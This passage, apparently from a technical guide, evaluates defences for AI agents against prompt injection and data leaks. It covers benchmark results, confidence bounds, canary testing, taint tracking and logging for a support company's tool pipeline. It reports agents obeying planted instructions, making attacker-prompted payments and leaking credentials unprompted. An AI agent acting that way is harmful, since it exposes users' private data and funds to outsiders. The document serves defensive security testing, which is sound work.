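The runtime should fill in this prompt from the call graph and the labels, because a model that has read a stranger's text might describe the call misleadingly. If the reachable set contains an "unknown" entry, the prompt should list it as a recipient. An approval should cover only the exact text and recipients in the prompt, so any change to either requires a new approval.

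Even a good prompt doesn't help if every German report raises the same question, because repeated requests don't teach the employee anything about the translation provider. An administrator should decide once, either by vetting the provider and adding it to the label or by turning translation off. Employees can then decide the cases that depend on the particular customer, such as whether a complaint about a medical device should leave the company at all.

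## What each approach costs and how much protection it has shown

Researchers have tested most of the defences above, usually reporting how much legitimate work the agent still completes and how many attacks succeed. Both figures depend heavily on the model, the tasks and the attacks, so the support company can't just pick the defence with the best numbers.

### How the benchmarks keep score

Most of these tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and banking. Each attack pairs a user task with an attacker's goal. Banking has 16 tasks and nine goals, which make 144 pairs, and the four settings have 949 pairs in total. During an attack, a tool returns text containing a planted instruction to pursue the attacker's goal.

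A program scores each run from the agent's tool calls or the final state of the simulated accounts. If the Munich request were a task, the program might look for an email to the manager with the right facts, and then for an email to the attacker. This gives two rates:

utility = runs that complete the user's task / all runs

attack success rate = attack runs that reach the attacker's goal / all attack runs

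Researchers measure utility on clean runs, attack runs, or both. An undefended agent that follows the attacker's instructions often abandons the user's task, so a defence can raise utility on attack runs while lowering it on clean runs.

AgentDyn extends AgentDojo with harder tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. Its shopping part pairs each of 20 user tasks with nine attacks. The scoring is similar to AgentDojo's, but Summers and colleagues point out that an AgentDyn document can contain both a planted instruction and information the agent needs, so a defence that discards every untrusted document would fail the task.

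Benchmark scores can also be misleading. AgentLeak, a benchmark for private data, scores only leaks, so an agent that refused every request would get a perfect result. Three tasks in AgentThreatBench, which covers several kinds of attack on agents, require an exact phrase in the answer. Kravchenko and colleagues found that APPA failed these tasks on almost every run, even when its answer was correct. These tasks account for about half of its failures in that part of the benchmark.

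### One system with labels on and off

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, built a system whose label checks they could switch off, so the cost of labels can be separated from that of everything else. For each request, a model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and it never reads what the tools return. A checker then follows the labels through the plan and rejects the whole plan if a step would send data to a tool not cleared for it or feed untrusted data to a tool that needs trusted input.

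They ran SPA once through AgentDojo in each setting, using OpenAI's small model gpt-5.4-nano.

| | Labels off | Labels on |
|---|---|---|
| Utility on 97 clean runs | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Successful attacks in 949 runs | 4 | 0 |
| Runs that got as far as carrying out the plan | About 81% | About 37% |

The utility figures give more weight to settings with more attack runs. Counting every task equally gives almost the same result, 52.6% and 27.8%.

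Labels therefore stopped four attacks but also prevented nearly half of the legitimate work. All four attacks hit the same banking task, so they may reflect one weakness in the plans. The comparison covers only versions of SPA, so it doesn't show how many attacks an ordinary agent on the same model would have allowed. The low number of successful attacks with labels off could come from planning in advance, the model's own resistance, or both.

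Girrens and Wang also split the AgentDojo tasks into several requests, so that later requests reuse stored results. On these tasks, labels lowered utility from 62.5% to 35.3% and attack success from 0.3% to 0.2%. With labels on, two of the attacks that AgentDojo counted as successful came from runs in which SPA had already rejected the plan.

The support company is unlikely to lose the same 24 points. Most of the loss came from trust labels, which blocked plans that used outside data in sensitive calls, such as paying a bill, where the account number has to come from the bill itself. The company's main rule limits who may receive data, and its emails go to the address in its own account record. SPA also checks all of a call's arguments together, so one untrusted value blocks the call, whereas FIDES can set a condition for each argument.

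SPA's planner doesn't get a second attempt after a refusal either. Summers and colleagues compared three responses to a violation on AgentDyn, using the open model Qwen3 235B. Ending the run at the first violation lowered task success by 36.2 points, and a vague warning lowered it by 10.5 points. Specific advice on correcting the call raised it 6.5 points above the undefended agent's. All three responses kept successful attacks near zero.

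### Results for the other defences

Summers and colleagues tested Environment Steering on four benchmarks, with five open models. These are the average changes compared with no defence.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Task success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, workspace only | 560 | +12.7 points | −23.7 points |
| AgentDyn | 560 | +6.5 points | −40.9 points |
| AgentLeak | 2,000 | Not scored | −66.9 points |
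| WildClawBench, safety tasks | 10 | +8 points | −25 points |

The defence left attack success between 0.2% and 14%, depending on the benchmark. The gains in task success come from attack runs, where steering returns a hijacked agent to the user's task, so they don't show how much the rules reduce task success on clean requests. One sign of such a reduction is that Kimi K2.5, which had almost no trouble with AgentDojo undefended, completed fewer tasks with the defence because some rules were too strict. WildClawBench has only ten safety tasks, too few to support strong conclusions.

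No attacks succeeded in APPA's 1,320 protected runs on GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Of these runs, 600 used Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office scenarios that Kravchenko and colleagues wrote themselves, and 720 used AgentThreatBench. Each model ran each scenario five times under each of two prompts, one of which encouraged the agent to follow embedded instructions.

APPA reduced task completion much more on AgentThreatBench than on Bench-Corp. On Bench-Corp, it completed 89.2% of tasks, against 91.0% for the same agent with its rules left open. On AgentThreatBench, it completed 70.8%, against 90.0% for an ordinary agent. The Bench-Corp result probably makes APPA look better because that benchmark's scenarios suit APPA's recovery routes.

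*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns a written policy into fixed rules that check each tool call. A model proposes the rules and ordinary software rejects defective ones, but the checks themselves use no model. AgentDojo supplies no policies, so the researchers wrote a one-page policy for each setting. In banking, with the open model gemma-4-26B, attack success fell from 46.5% to zero in 288 attack runs, two for each pair of user task and attack. Without attacks, the share of tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8% over 48 runs, a difference small enough to be chance.

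In the other three settings, NOMOS left attack success at 3.6% or less, but clean utility fell by as much as 76 points. The rules block actions on any recipient or other target that the user didn't name, and some legitimate tasks require such actions. On a separate customer-service benchmark, NOMOS raised task success for an airline agent from 39.2% to 47.6%. That benchmark already counts a forbidden booking change as a failed task, because it leaves the final database wrong, so preventing one can only help the score. The gain could be due to chance, but success in two to four attempts in a row, a stricter measure, improved by more than chance would explain.

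Muruaga measured utility and security separately for the gateway that bans combinations of actions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 under strict rules, utility over the 949 AgentDojo pairs fell by an average of 13.9 points across three runs. The loss ranged from 4.0 points in travel to 18.8 in banking. When a simulated person approved the high-impact calls, utility fell by 8.6 points.

To test security, Muruaga had the test software insert the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, rather than relying on planted text to fool the model. This was done in 609 test pairs with Claude Haiku 4.5. No attempt to send data out succeeded with the gateway, compared with 75% to 100% without it. Eighteen attacks of other kinds got through. In 14 of them, the attacker's call had the same action type as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event. In the other four, the list of banned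 pairs was missing an entry.

Two sets of figures for CaMeL are quite different. According to Yu and colleagues, the Google DeepMind team that built it reported 77% utility in its main setup, against 84% without the defence, and utility losses of 3 to 32 points across six model configurations. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, later ran CaMeL's published code on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. Utility fell from 63.54% to 29.97%, and attack success fell from 30.66% to zero.

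| Defence | Model | Test | Change in utility | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA's labels | gpt-5.4-nano | AgentDojo, 97 clean and 949 attack runs | −24.0 points, clean | 0 of 949 |
| Environment Steering | Qwen3 235B | AgentDyn, 560 attack tasks | +6.5 points, under attack | 0% |
| APPA | Three models | Bench-Corp, 600 runs | −1.8 points | 0 of 600 |
| APPA | Three models | AgentThreatBench, 720 runs | −19.2 points | 0 of 720 |
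| NOMOS | gemma-4-26B | AgentDojo banking, 48 clean and 288 attack runs | −8.3 points, clean | 0 of 288 |
| Muruaga's gateway, strict | Claude Sonnet 4.6 for utility, Claude Haiku 4.5 for attacks | AgentDojo, 949 pairs three times for utility, 609 pairs for attacks | −13.9 points, under attack | 18 of 609 |
| CaMeL, its builders' main setup | Not comparable with the rerun | AgentDojo | −7 points | Zero for some models |
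| CaMeL, rerun by Wen and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | AgentDojo | −33.6 points, clean | 0% |

### Why the rows can't be ranked

Environment Steering gained its points on attack runs, while CaMeL's larger loss in the rerun came on clean runs, so these figures don't establish that Environment Steering is the best of these approaches and CaMeL the worst. Under attack, CaMeL lost 14.9 points in the same rerun, less than half its loss on clean runs.

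The model matters as well. CaMeL's privileged model has to write a correct program before reading any data, which is hard for a small, old model like GPT-4o-mini. A stronger model would probably lose less. The wide range in the builders' own figures fits this explanation, but no test here changed only the model.

The planted texts in older benchmarks no longer fool stronger models. Kravchenko and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna, without any defence, obeyed none of them in 160 AgentDojo workspace runs, whereas GPT-4o had complied in 31%. Any defence would show zero successful attacks there, even one that did nothing, so they left AgentDojo out. Muruaga avoids this problem by inserting the calls, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model falls for the text. Yu and colleagues instead counted how often the agent attempted the attacker's call. In banking, it did so in 122 of the 288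 protected runs, and the gate blocked the call every time.

Whether an attack succeeds also depends on when the agent reads the planted text. In undefended GPT-4o-mini runs with four tool calls, Wen and colleagues found that 60.53% of attacks succeeded if the agent read the text in the first round, 15.38% in the second and none in the fourth. Attacks on the same agent will therefore succeed more often in a benchmark that places more injections early.

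Reported results vary for Progent, which restricts tools through rules on their names and arguments. Its developers reported that attack success fell from 39.9% to zero with handwritten rules, and to 1.0% with rules that a model wrote for each request. Muruaga also measured zero with handwritten rules. With model-written rules, Yu and colleagues measured 5.6% on gemma-4-26B in banking, and Wen and colleagues measured 7.17% with GPT-4o-mini on all of AgentDojo.

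Yu and colleagues traced 12 of the 16 attacks that got past Progent to two tasks. In both, the user asked the agent to pay a bill but gave no account number, so the rules a model derived from the request couldn't specify the recipient. The company's rule for the Munich request avoids this problem by taking the manager's address from the account record.

Researchers also configure the rival defences they compare with. On Bench-Corp, two versions of FIDES let through 26% to 35% of attacks, but Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies, which didn't cover several of the restrictions that the scenarios test. They note that the result applies only to these configurations.

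### What zero observed attacks supports

A defence that stopped every attack in a test may still fail on the next one. Suppose that each attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the upper end of a 95% confidence bound. For APPA's 1,320 runs it is 0.23%, for SPA's 949 it is 0.32%, and for the 288 banking runs of NOMOS it is 1.0%.

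If the support agent read ten planted instructions a day, an attack success rate of 0.23% would mean about one successful attack every six weeks. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that.

The runs aren't independent either, so the bound is too low. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that their repetitions reuse 20 and 24 task designs. If only those 44 designs counted as separate trials, the bound would be 3/44, or 6.8%. SPA's 949 attack runs use 97 user tasks, so the same calculation gives 3.1%. The right number of trials is between the number of distinct tasks and the number of runs, since repeated runs of one task add some information.

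Even the wider bound holds only for attacks like those in the test, whereas a real attacker can study the defence and repeat whatever works. Wen and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on their own system, AgentSys, which passes each tool result to a temporary worker agent and lets only the requested fields return to the main agent. The standard attack succeeded in 0.78% of runs, an attack designed for AgentSys in 1.43%, and one that another model refined automatically in 2.06% overall and 6.94% in banking.

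An attack can also cause harm when the benchmark records zero successful attacks. In 8 of the 288 banking runs, an agent behind the NOMOS gate made a payment that the planted text had prompted, but to someone already in the user's payment history. With Llama-3.3-70B, this happened in 11 of 140 runs and moved $41,250 in simulated money. The benchmark recorded no successful attacks in either set of runs because no money reached the attacker's account.

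### Calls inside a tool go almost untested

In all of these tests, the defence acts on calls that the agent or its runtime makes. None of the tests includes anything like the translation provider behind make_report, whose name never appears in a call. Summers and colleagues say that the benchmarks they studied rarely inspect how a tool executes and often judge safety from inputs and outputs alone. They say future benchmarks should include data flows inside tools.

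The other studies have the same gap:

- Girrens and Wang allow for a compromised tool in their list of threats, but their attack runs plant text in what the tools return.
- Wen and colleagues assume that an attacker can change a tool's output but not the tool. Their worker agents do make further calls, which the runtime carries out and can check.
- Yu and colleagues check the arguments the agent proposes.
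- Muruaga inserts the attacker's call into the agent's own sequence of calls.

Kravchenko and colleagues come closest to testing a tool that contacts an undeclared firm. In their scenario, a tool reads a confidential file and emails it in a single call. But APPA relies on an accurate description of the tool, so the scenario doesn't test undeclared contacts.

APPA could therefore have had 1,320 clean runs even if a customer's complaint reached the translation provider every time the agent made a German report, or if a mail tool sent hidden copies, as in the Postmark incident. The figures measure how well a defence applies its rules to the calls it can observe. Whether those rules describe the right destinations depends on the company's reachable sets, which no benchmark score measures.

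### Tokens, delay and preparation

Defences that add model calls increase the bill for every request. Wen and colleagues counted the tokens that GPT-4o-mini used on AgentDojo.

| Defence | Tokens, in millions | Clean utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 63.54% |
| Progent | 2.60 | 63.42% |
| AgentSys | 3.25 | 64.36% |
| CaMeL | 6.09 | 29.97% |

CaMeL used about seven times as many tokens as the undefended agent and completed fewer than half as many tasks. If both ratios held in ordinary use, each completed task would take roughly 16 times as many tokens. For a short support request, those tokens may still cost only a few cents, and the increase would matter less with a model that completed more of the tasks.

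Fixed rules add almost no delay. The NOMOS gate took about 3 microseconds per decision, and Muruaga's gateway took at most 0.24 milliseconds for 99% of decisions, excluding network time. Yu and colleagues also built a checker that had a model review every call that would change data. It made 347 model calls over 250 simulated conversations and raised the average time per conversation from 21.3 to 37.1 seconds. The support company should therefore use a model to check calls only where ordinary code can't decide, such as whether a free-text summary reveals a customer's illness.

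Most of the work for fixed rules comes up front, when someone has to describe the tools and write the rules. For the Slack setting, Muruaga sorted 11 tools into six action types and wrote five bans. SPA needs a policy for what each tool may receive and a label for what it returns. For Environment Steering, Summers and colleagues corrected the rules for ten tasks by hand as worked examples for the model that drafted the rest.

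A model can reduce this work, but its drafts need checking. NOMOS kept only 10 of the 79 rules that the model proposed for the airline agent. One draft, based on the clause "authenticate the user before any action", blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools that handle the login. In a separate test without the software checks, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules could never have worked.

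Human review is another cost, and benchmarks tend to understate it. Muruaga's simulated approvals recovered 5.3 points of utility without taking anyone's time.

### When the stricter rule is worth it

Suppose the support agent handles 1,000 legitimate tasks a day. An allowlist alone blocks 4% of them, and an allowlist with labels blocks 15%. An employee reviews each blocked task in one minute, which costs €0.60. These figures are all invented.

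| | Allowlist | Allowlist and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate tasks blocked per day | 40 | 150 |
| Review time per day | 40 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Review cost per day | €24 | €90 |

Labels cost an extra €66 a day. They are worth it if

d × q × L > €66,

where d is the number of leaks per day that labels would block and the allowlist would miss, q is the share of those that the reviewer then refuses, and L is the cost of one leak. If a leak costs €20,000 and the reviewer refuses every one, labels pay for themselves once they catch one leak in about 300 days.

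But reviewers who face 150 questions a day won't refuse every leak. If they refuse only 5%, the rate that Anthropic's testers fell to after 50 or more prompts, labels would have to block a leak about every 15 days to be worth the same money. If a review takes five minutes instead of one, the extra cost rises to €330 a day, and labels would have to block a leak every three days.

The company can gain more by reducing the number of questions sent to a person than by speeding up the answers. If the agent could correct two-thirds of the refusals under the stricter rule, as systems with specific advice and recovery routes aim to do, 50 tasks a day would reach a person. That is ten more than under the allowlist and costs an extra €6 a day. Preventing one leak in nine years would cover the extra cost, assuming the reviewer is attentive.

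The value of d depends on whether the company's approved destinations may receive different data. If every firm on the allowlist may receive everything the agent can read, labels add no protection beyond the allowlist, and the company should not use them. If the translation provider may receive product manuals but not complaints, every German report about a complaint is a leak that the allowlist permits, even without an attacker. At two such reports a day and an assumed harm of €50 each, labels would prevent €100 of harm a day for €66, provided the reviewers refuse both. Turning translation off would prevent the same harm without any reviews.

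## Testing the finished pipeline

No published benchmark covers the support company's own tools, so the company has to test its pipeline itself. It can put unique false values, called canaries, in each private source, run the agent on ordinary tasks, and search for those values wherever data leaves the pipeline. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards agency, calls this "tainting". Its simplest example is a false name and email address in an internal database. If a message arrives at that address, an outsider probably has a copy of the database.

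### The test procedure

1. Create a test account with invented data, so that a failed test exposes no real customer. Put a different marked value in each private field.
2. Write down who may receive each value, and the reachable set of each tool.
3. Run ordinary tasks on the test account, such as the Munich request, several times and in fresh sessions.
4. Record what leaves every point the company controls: the runtime, the gateway, the network proxy and the mail server.
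5. Search the records for each marked value, and compare the places where it appears with the lists from step 2.
6. Make a call that the rules must refuse.
7. Run a task that involves nothing private.

A marked value should survive ordinary processing. A code such as QX-58213-K in the complaint will probably come through translation unchanged, but an unusual sentence won't. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which plants codes to trace agents to their owners, found that almost all of them survived ordinary web processing. Fewer survived when a language model extracted the text first, though the rate stayed above 60% for every visible code it reported. A missing code may mean only that the model dropped it, which is one reason to repeat each task. Another is that, by the 3/n bound, 30 clean runs still allow a leak rate of up to about 10%.

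The search should tolerate small changes. *AgentFairBench* (2026) first looks for an exact match, ignoring capitals and extra spaces. It then slides a window of the code's length along the text and computes

similarity = 1 − (character edits needed / length of the longer string).

One wrong character in a ten-character code gives a score of 0.9. The company has to choose the cut-off, and the task with nothing private helps it choose. In that task, the agent could turn the public product manual into a PDF and email it to a colleague. If the search finds a marked value there, the cut-off is probably too loose. If the runtime refuses a call, one of the rules is too strict.

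Without step 6, a test with no violations could mean only that the agent happened to follow the rules while the checks were off. The company should insert the forbidden call directly into the runtime, as Muruaga did, because a model might decline to make it. The call could email the marked complaint to an unlisted address that the company secretly owns, so that a failure sends false data back to the company. The company should test the proxy separately, for example by trying to connect to an unlisted host. In both tests, the log should name the rule that refused the attempt, since a timeout can look like a refusal.

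### A marked value at the translation provider

Suppose the company has turned translation off, has its own model write the German, and lists R(make_report) as the document service and the image host. The company runs the Munich request on the test account, with QX-58213-K in the complaint. Its contract with the document service includes a right to inspect, so the service hands over a log of its outgoing requests for that account.

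| Record | Recipient | Is the code there? | May the recipient have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime, web_search | Search provider | No | No |
| Runtime, make_report | Document service | Yes | Yes |
| Document service's log | Image host | No | Yes |
| Document service's log | Translation provider | Yes | No |
| Mail server | The account's manager | Yes | Yes |

Setting translation to "off" in the document service stops only the translation. The service still sends every text to the translation provider to detect its language.

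The reachable set was wrong, and the company should correct it to again include the document service, the translation provider and the image host. The label on the complaint was right, and the runtime compared it properly with the set it had. After the correction, the runtime refuses the same call because the translation provider isn't in the label. Adding the provider to the label would also make the test pass, but it would approve a firm that nobody has vetted. Once the runtime refuses the call, the company can ask the vendor to turn off language detection, or vet the provider.

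Other results call for other repairs.

| Where the marked value appeared | What to change |
|---|---|
| In the reachable set and the label | Nothing |
| In the reachable set but not the label | The check, which didn't run or has a fault |
| In the label but not the reachable set | The reachable set |
| In neither | The reachable set, and handle the result as a leak |

### How often agents leak without an attacker

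In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of this kind on agents that used eight MCP servers, including ones for files, databases, a browser and shell commands. All the servers were trustworthy and nobody attacked the agents. The researchers planted false credentials, such as access keys, and searched for them in later tool calls.

The benchmark has 147 tasks. Of these, 108 could move a credential along one of nine routes, such as from a web page to a local file. Another 27 resemble them but don't point the agent towards secrets, and 12 are harmless. Five models each did 723 runs, for a total of 3,615.

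Some tasks require copying secrets. If a user tells an agent to "copy everything" in a project folder, the agent disobeys if it leaves out the credentials. Other tasks, such as writing a summary, a report or a script, can be done without copying secrets, and Li and colleagues count a leak as a policy violation only in these tasks. They sorted the tasks before running any. Two outside annotators later sorted them independently and agreed with each other on 138 of the 147.

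GPT-5.4 moved credentials in 81.0% of the 63 runs that required copying and in 13.5% of the 288 that didn't. When the task requires copying, the company can't fix the problem by telling the agent to be careful, because that instruction would contradict the request, so it has to limit where the copy can go.

| Model | Runs that leaked against policy | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.5% | 85.3% |
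| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 78.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 27.1% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.5% | 71.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 41.3% | 92.2% |

The model that completed the most tasks also leaked the most, but leakage depended even more on the route than on the model. GPT-5.4 leaked data against policy in 66.7% of runs that moved data from a web page into local storage, 20.5% of runs that turned a configuration file into a script, and none that moved data between files. For every model, the web route leaked the most or nearly the most. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because a web page mixes secrets with ordinary content, whereas a database query can leave out a column. A read_account tool that returns the whole record has the same weakness as a web page, so the company should test it first.

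The researchers ran the tasks under three data conditions: a set of realistic false credentials, a second such set, and values in an obvious test format. On the same 108 tasks, GPT-5.4 leaked in 25.9% of runs with the first set and 20.4% with the second, a difference that could be due to chance. The scoring rules define the leak rate in the third condition as zero, so that condition can't measure false alarms. The company's harmless task should go through the real search.

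Li and colleagues also tried three levels of instructions to the model: a general privacy reminder, explicit rules for removing secrets, and detailed guidance with examples of safe output. For GPT-5.4, the detailed guidance cut policy violations from 40 of 288 runs (13.9%) to one (0.3%). The agent completed 80.5% of tasks, compared with 79.4% without instructions. The other models improved less. The next table shows all leaks under one set of credentials, including those in tasks that require copying.

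| Model | No instructions | Reminder | Removal rules | Detailed guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.3% | 19.6% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47.2% | 47.2% | 25.0% | 12.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 50.9% | 48.1% | 30.6% | 26.9% |

Detailed guidance takes almost no effort to add, so the support company should add it, measure the effect on its own model, and keep the checks in software. The researchers' rates won't carry over to the support agent because they designed all the tasks themselves, ran each combination once per model, and used eight servers, none of which sent email.

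A software guard that strips marked values from outgoing calls also helped, but only partly. In 39 paired runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the web route, it cut the share of unsafe runs from 79.5% to 51.3%, with little change in completed tasks. Li and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim that such a guard had stopped all unsafe writes for four of the five models, because they found nothing that reproduced it. In a larger but less controlled comparison, some marked values still came in through a second page-fetching tool that the guard didn't treat as a source, so the company should mark everything that any tool can read.

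### When the data changes on the way

A search for exact strings fails when the agent rewrites the data. If the complaint says that a customer "was billed twice in March" and the agent translates this into German, the two sentences may share no useful string. Encoding causes the same problem because it changes the characters but not the content. The company can work out common encodings of each marked value in advance and search for those too, but it can't list every paraphrase.

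Li and colleagues' search catches whole credentials and unbroken pieces of at least ten characters. To estimate what it missed, they had a language model reread 150 of the 698 runs that had read secrets but that the search had not flagged. The model flagged 12 of them (8.0%). Four contained fragments of a credential, and eight revealed only a secret's type or location. This is one model's judgement, so it gives only a rough idea of how much the search missed.

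NeuroTaint, which Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe, looks for shared meaning and for cause as well as shared text. It works from the full log after the agent has finished:

1. It builds a graph of the tool calls that records which source each piece of data came from. It saves these records with anything the agent stores in memory, so it can connect a document from Monday to a report on Thursday.
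2. For each sensitive call, such as an email, it compares the arguments with every source that could have reached them. It looks for a planted marker, then for shared text, then for similar meaning.
3. It repeats the comparison of meaning on small pieces of the source, because one sentence hardly affects the overall meaning of a long page.
4. If nothing matches, it replaces the source with neutral text and has a language model judge whether the agent would still have made the same call. If not, it reports that the source influenced the call.

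The shared-text score is

score = length of the longest common subsequence / length of the shorter text,

where the longest common subsequence is the longest series of characters that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. NeuroTaint normally reports a match from 0.15 upwards. For meaning, it turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, with a usual threshold of 0.60.

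The last step can catch flows that are not visible in the arguments. Suppose a web page contains an instruction to send reports about faulty meters to a "compliance" address, and the agent follows it. The email contains only the customer's report, but without the page the agent would have sent it to the manager.

Cai and colleagues compared NeuroTaint with FIDES on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, data from an untrusted source reaches or influences a sensitive call.

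| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Real flows found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Share of alarms that were right (precision) | 92.1% | 50.5% |
| Share of real flows found (recall) | 93.5% | 54.0% |

The comparison favours NeuroTaint. FIDES is designed to block risky calls before they run, so a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool is enough to trigger an alarm. It also raised no alarms in four of the frameworks, possibly because of a setup problem, and this accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. On two older benchmarks, which score unsafe actions instead of data flows, the two systems did almost equally well.

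Fourteen of NeuroTaint's 16 false alarms came from scenarios where the output shared a topic with the source but didn't draw on it, and NeuroTaint got all of those scenarios wrong. Such overlaps would be common at the support company, whose reports, manuals and web searches all concern the same products. Real leaks would also be much rarer there than in TaintBench. If 10 of 1,000 runs contained a leak, NeuroTaint would raise about nine correct alarms and 79 false ones at its benchmark rates.

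A second model can sort the alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed all 203 and removed the 16 false ones, but also eight real flows. Its instructions were to treat any test marker as unsafe, a clue that wouldn't be present in ordinary work.

NeuroTaint can't stop an email because it runs after the email is sent. The company could search for marked values in every test run and use an audit like NeuroTaint's on a sample of runs, with read_account added to the audit's list of sources.

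### What to log for each call

These comparisons need good records. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, warns that many MCP implementations log nothing or only minimal operational data. It recommends recording the exact parameters of every call, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. For destination rules, the company should add a few more fields:

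- the time, and an identifier shared by every call in the same request;
- the tool's name, server address and version, and a hash of its definition;
- the labels on the arguments, and the reachable set that the runtime used;
- the decision, the rule behind it, and the name of anyone who approved an exception;
- the final recipients, as the proxy or mail server recorded them.

The shared identifier has become more important because the July 2026 version of MCP removed the session ID header that logs could use to group calls. The MCP project has instead documented how to carry standard tracing fields in a request's metadata. If the runtime, the gateway and a tool's server all record the same trace identifier, the company can join their logs into one chain. But an outside vendor may ignore the identifier or keep its logs private. One of the tracing fields, baggage, can hold arbitrary values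 that servers may pass on, so the company should keep customer data out of it.

Logs that record exact parameters contain the same complaints that the rules protect, so they need the same labels, and any agent that can read them needs the same checks.

### When to test again

Every event that makes the company recompute a reachable set should also lead to a new test of the tools involved, since a server can change after approval. Some further events leave the reachable set alone but can still change the result:

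- The company switches to a new model or rewrites the agent's instructions. A newer model may do worse on a particular route. GPT-5.4 leaked in 8 of 39 runs from configuration files to scripts, and GPT-5.2 in one.
- Someone edits a rule or a label, or updates the software that enforces them.
- A marked value appears somewhere unexpected, or a message arrives at a false email address.

MCP can help detect changed tools because servers can send a notice when their tool list changes. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* includes this notice among its standard log values. In the July 2026 version of MCP, a tool list also carries an expiry time, so the client knows when to fetch it again (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The company should hash each new list and retest if the hash differs from the stored one.

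The forbidden call and the harmless task use few enough resources to run every day. The full test can run monthly, together with the full call graph check.

### What the company can't test when another firm runs the tool

The test of make_report worked only because the document service shared its log. Without the log, the company would have seen only the text it sent and the file it got back, and both would have looked normal. Even with the log, the company has to trust that the service recorded everything. It also can't test how long the translation provider keeps the complaint, who there can read it, or whether the document service treats other inputs differently. A dishonest service could treat test accounts differently from real ones.

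The company can get some evidence about steps it can't log by planting false contact details. If it puts a different false email address in the text for each outside tool, a message to one address shows which tool's copy got out. NIST also describes planted data containing software that contacts the data's owner after a theft. Both methods work only if someone uses the data, so the absence of a message doesn't show that the data stayed where it should.

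The NSA recommends a local MCP server for private data. If the company ran the document software on its own servers, it could log the calls to the translation provider at its own proxy. It could keep the hosted version of make_report for product manuals and other public text.
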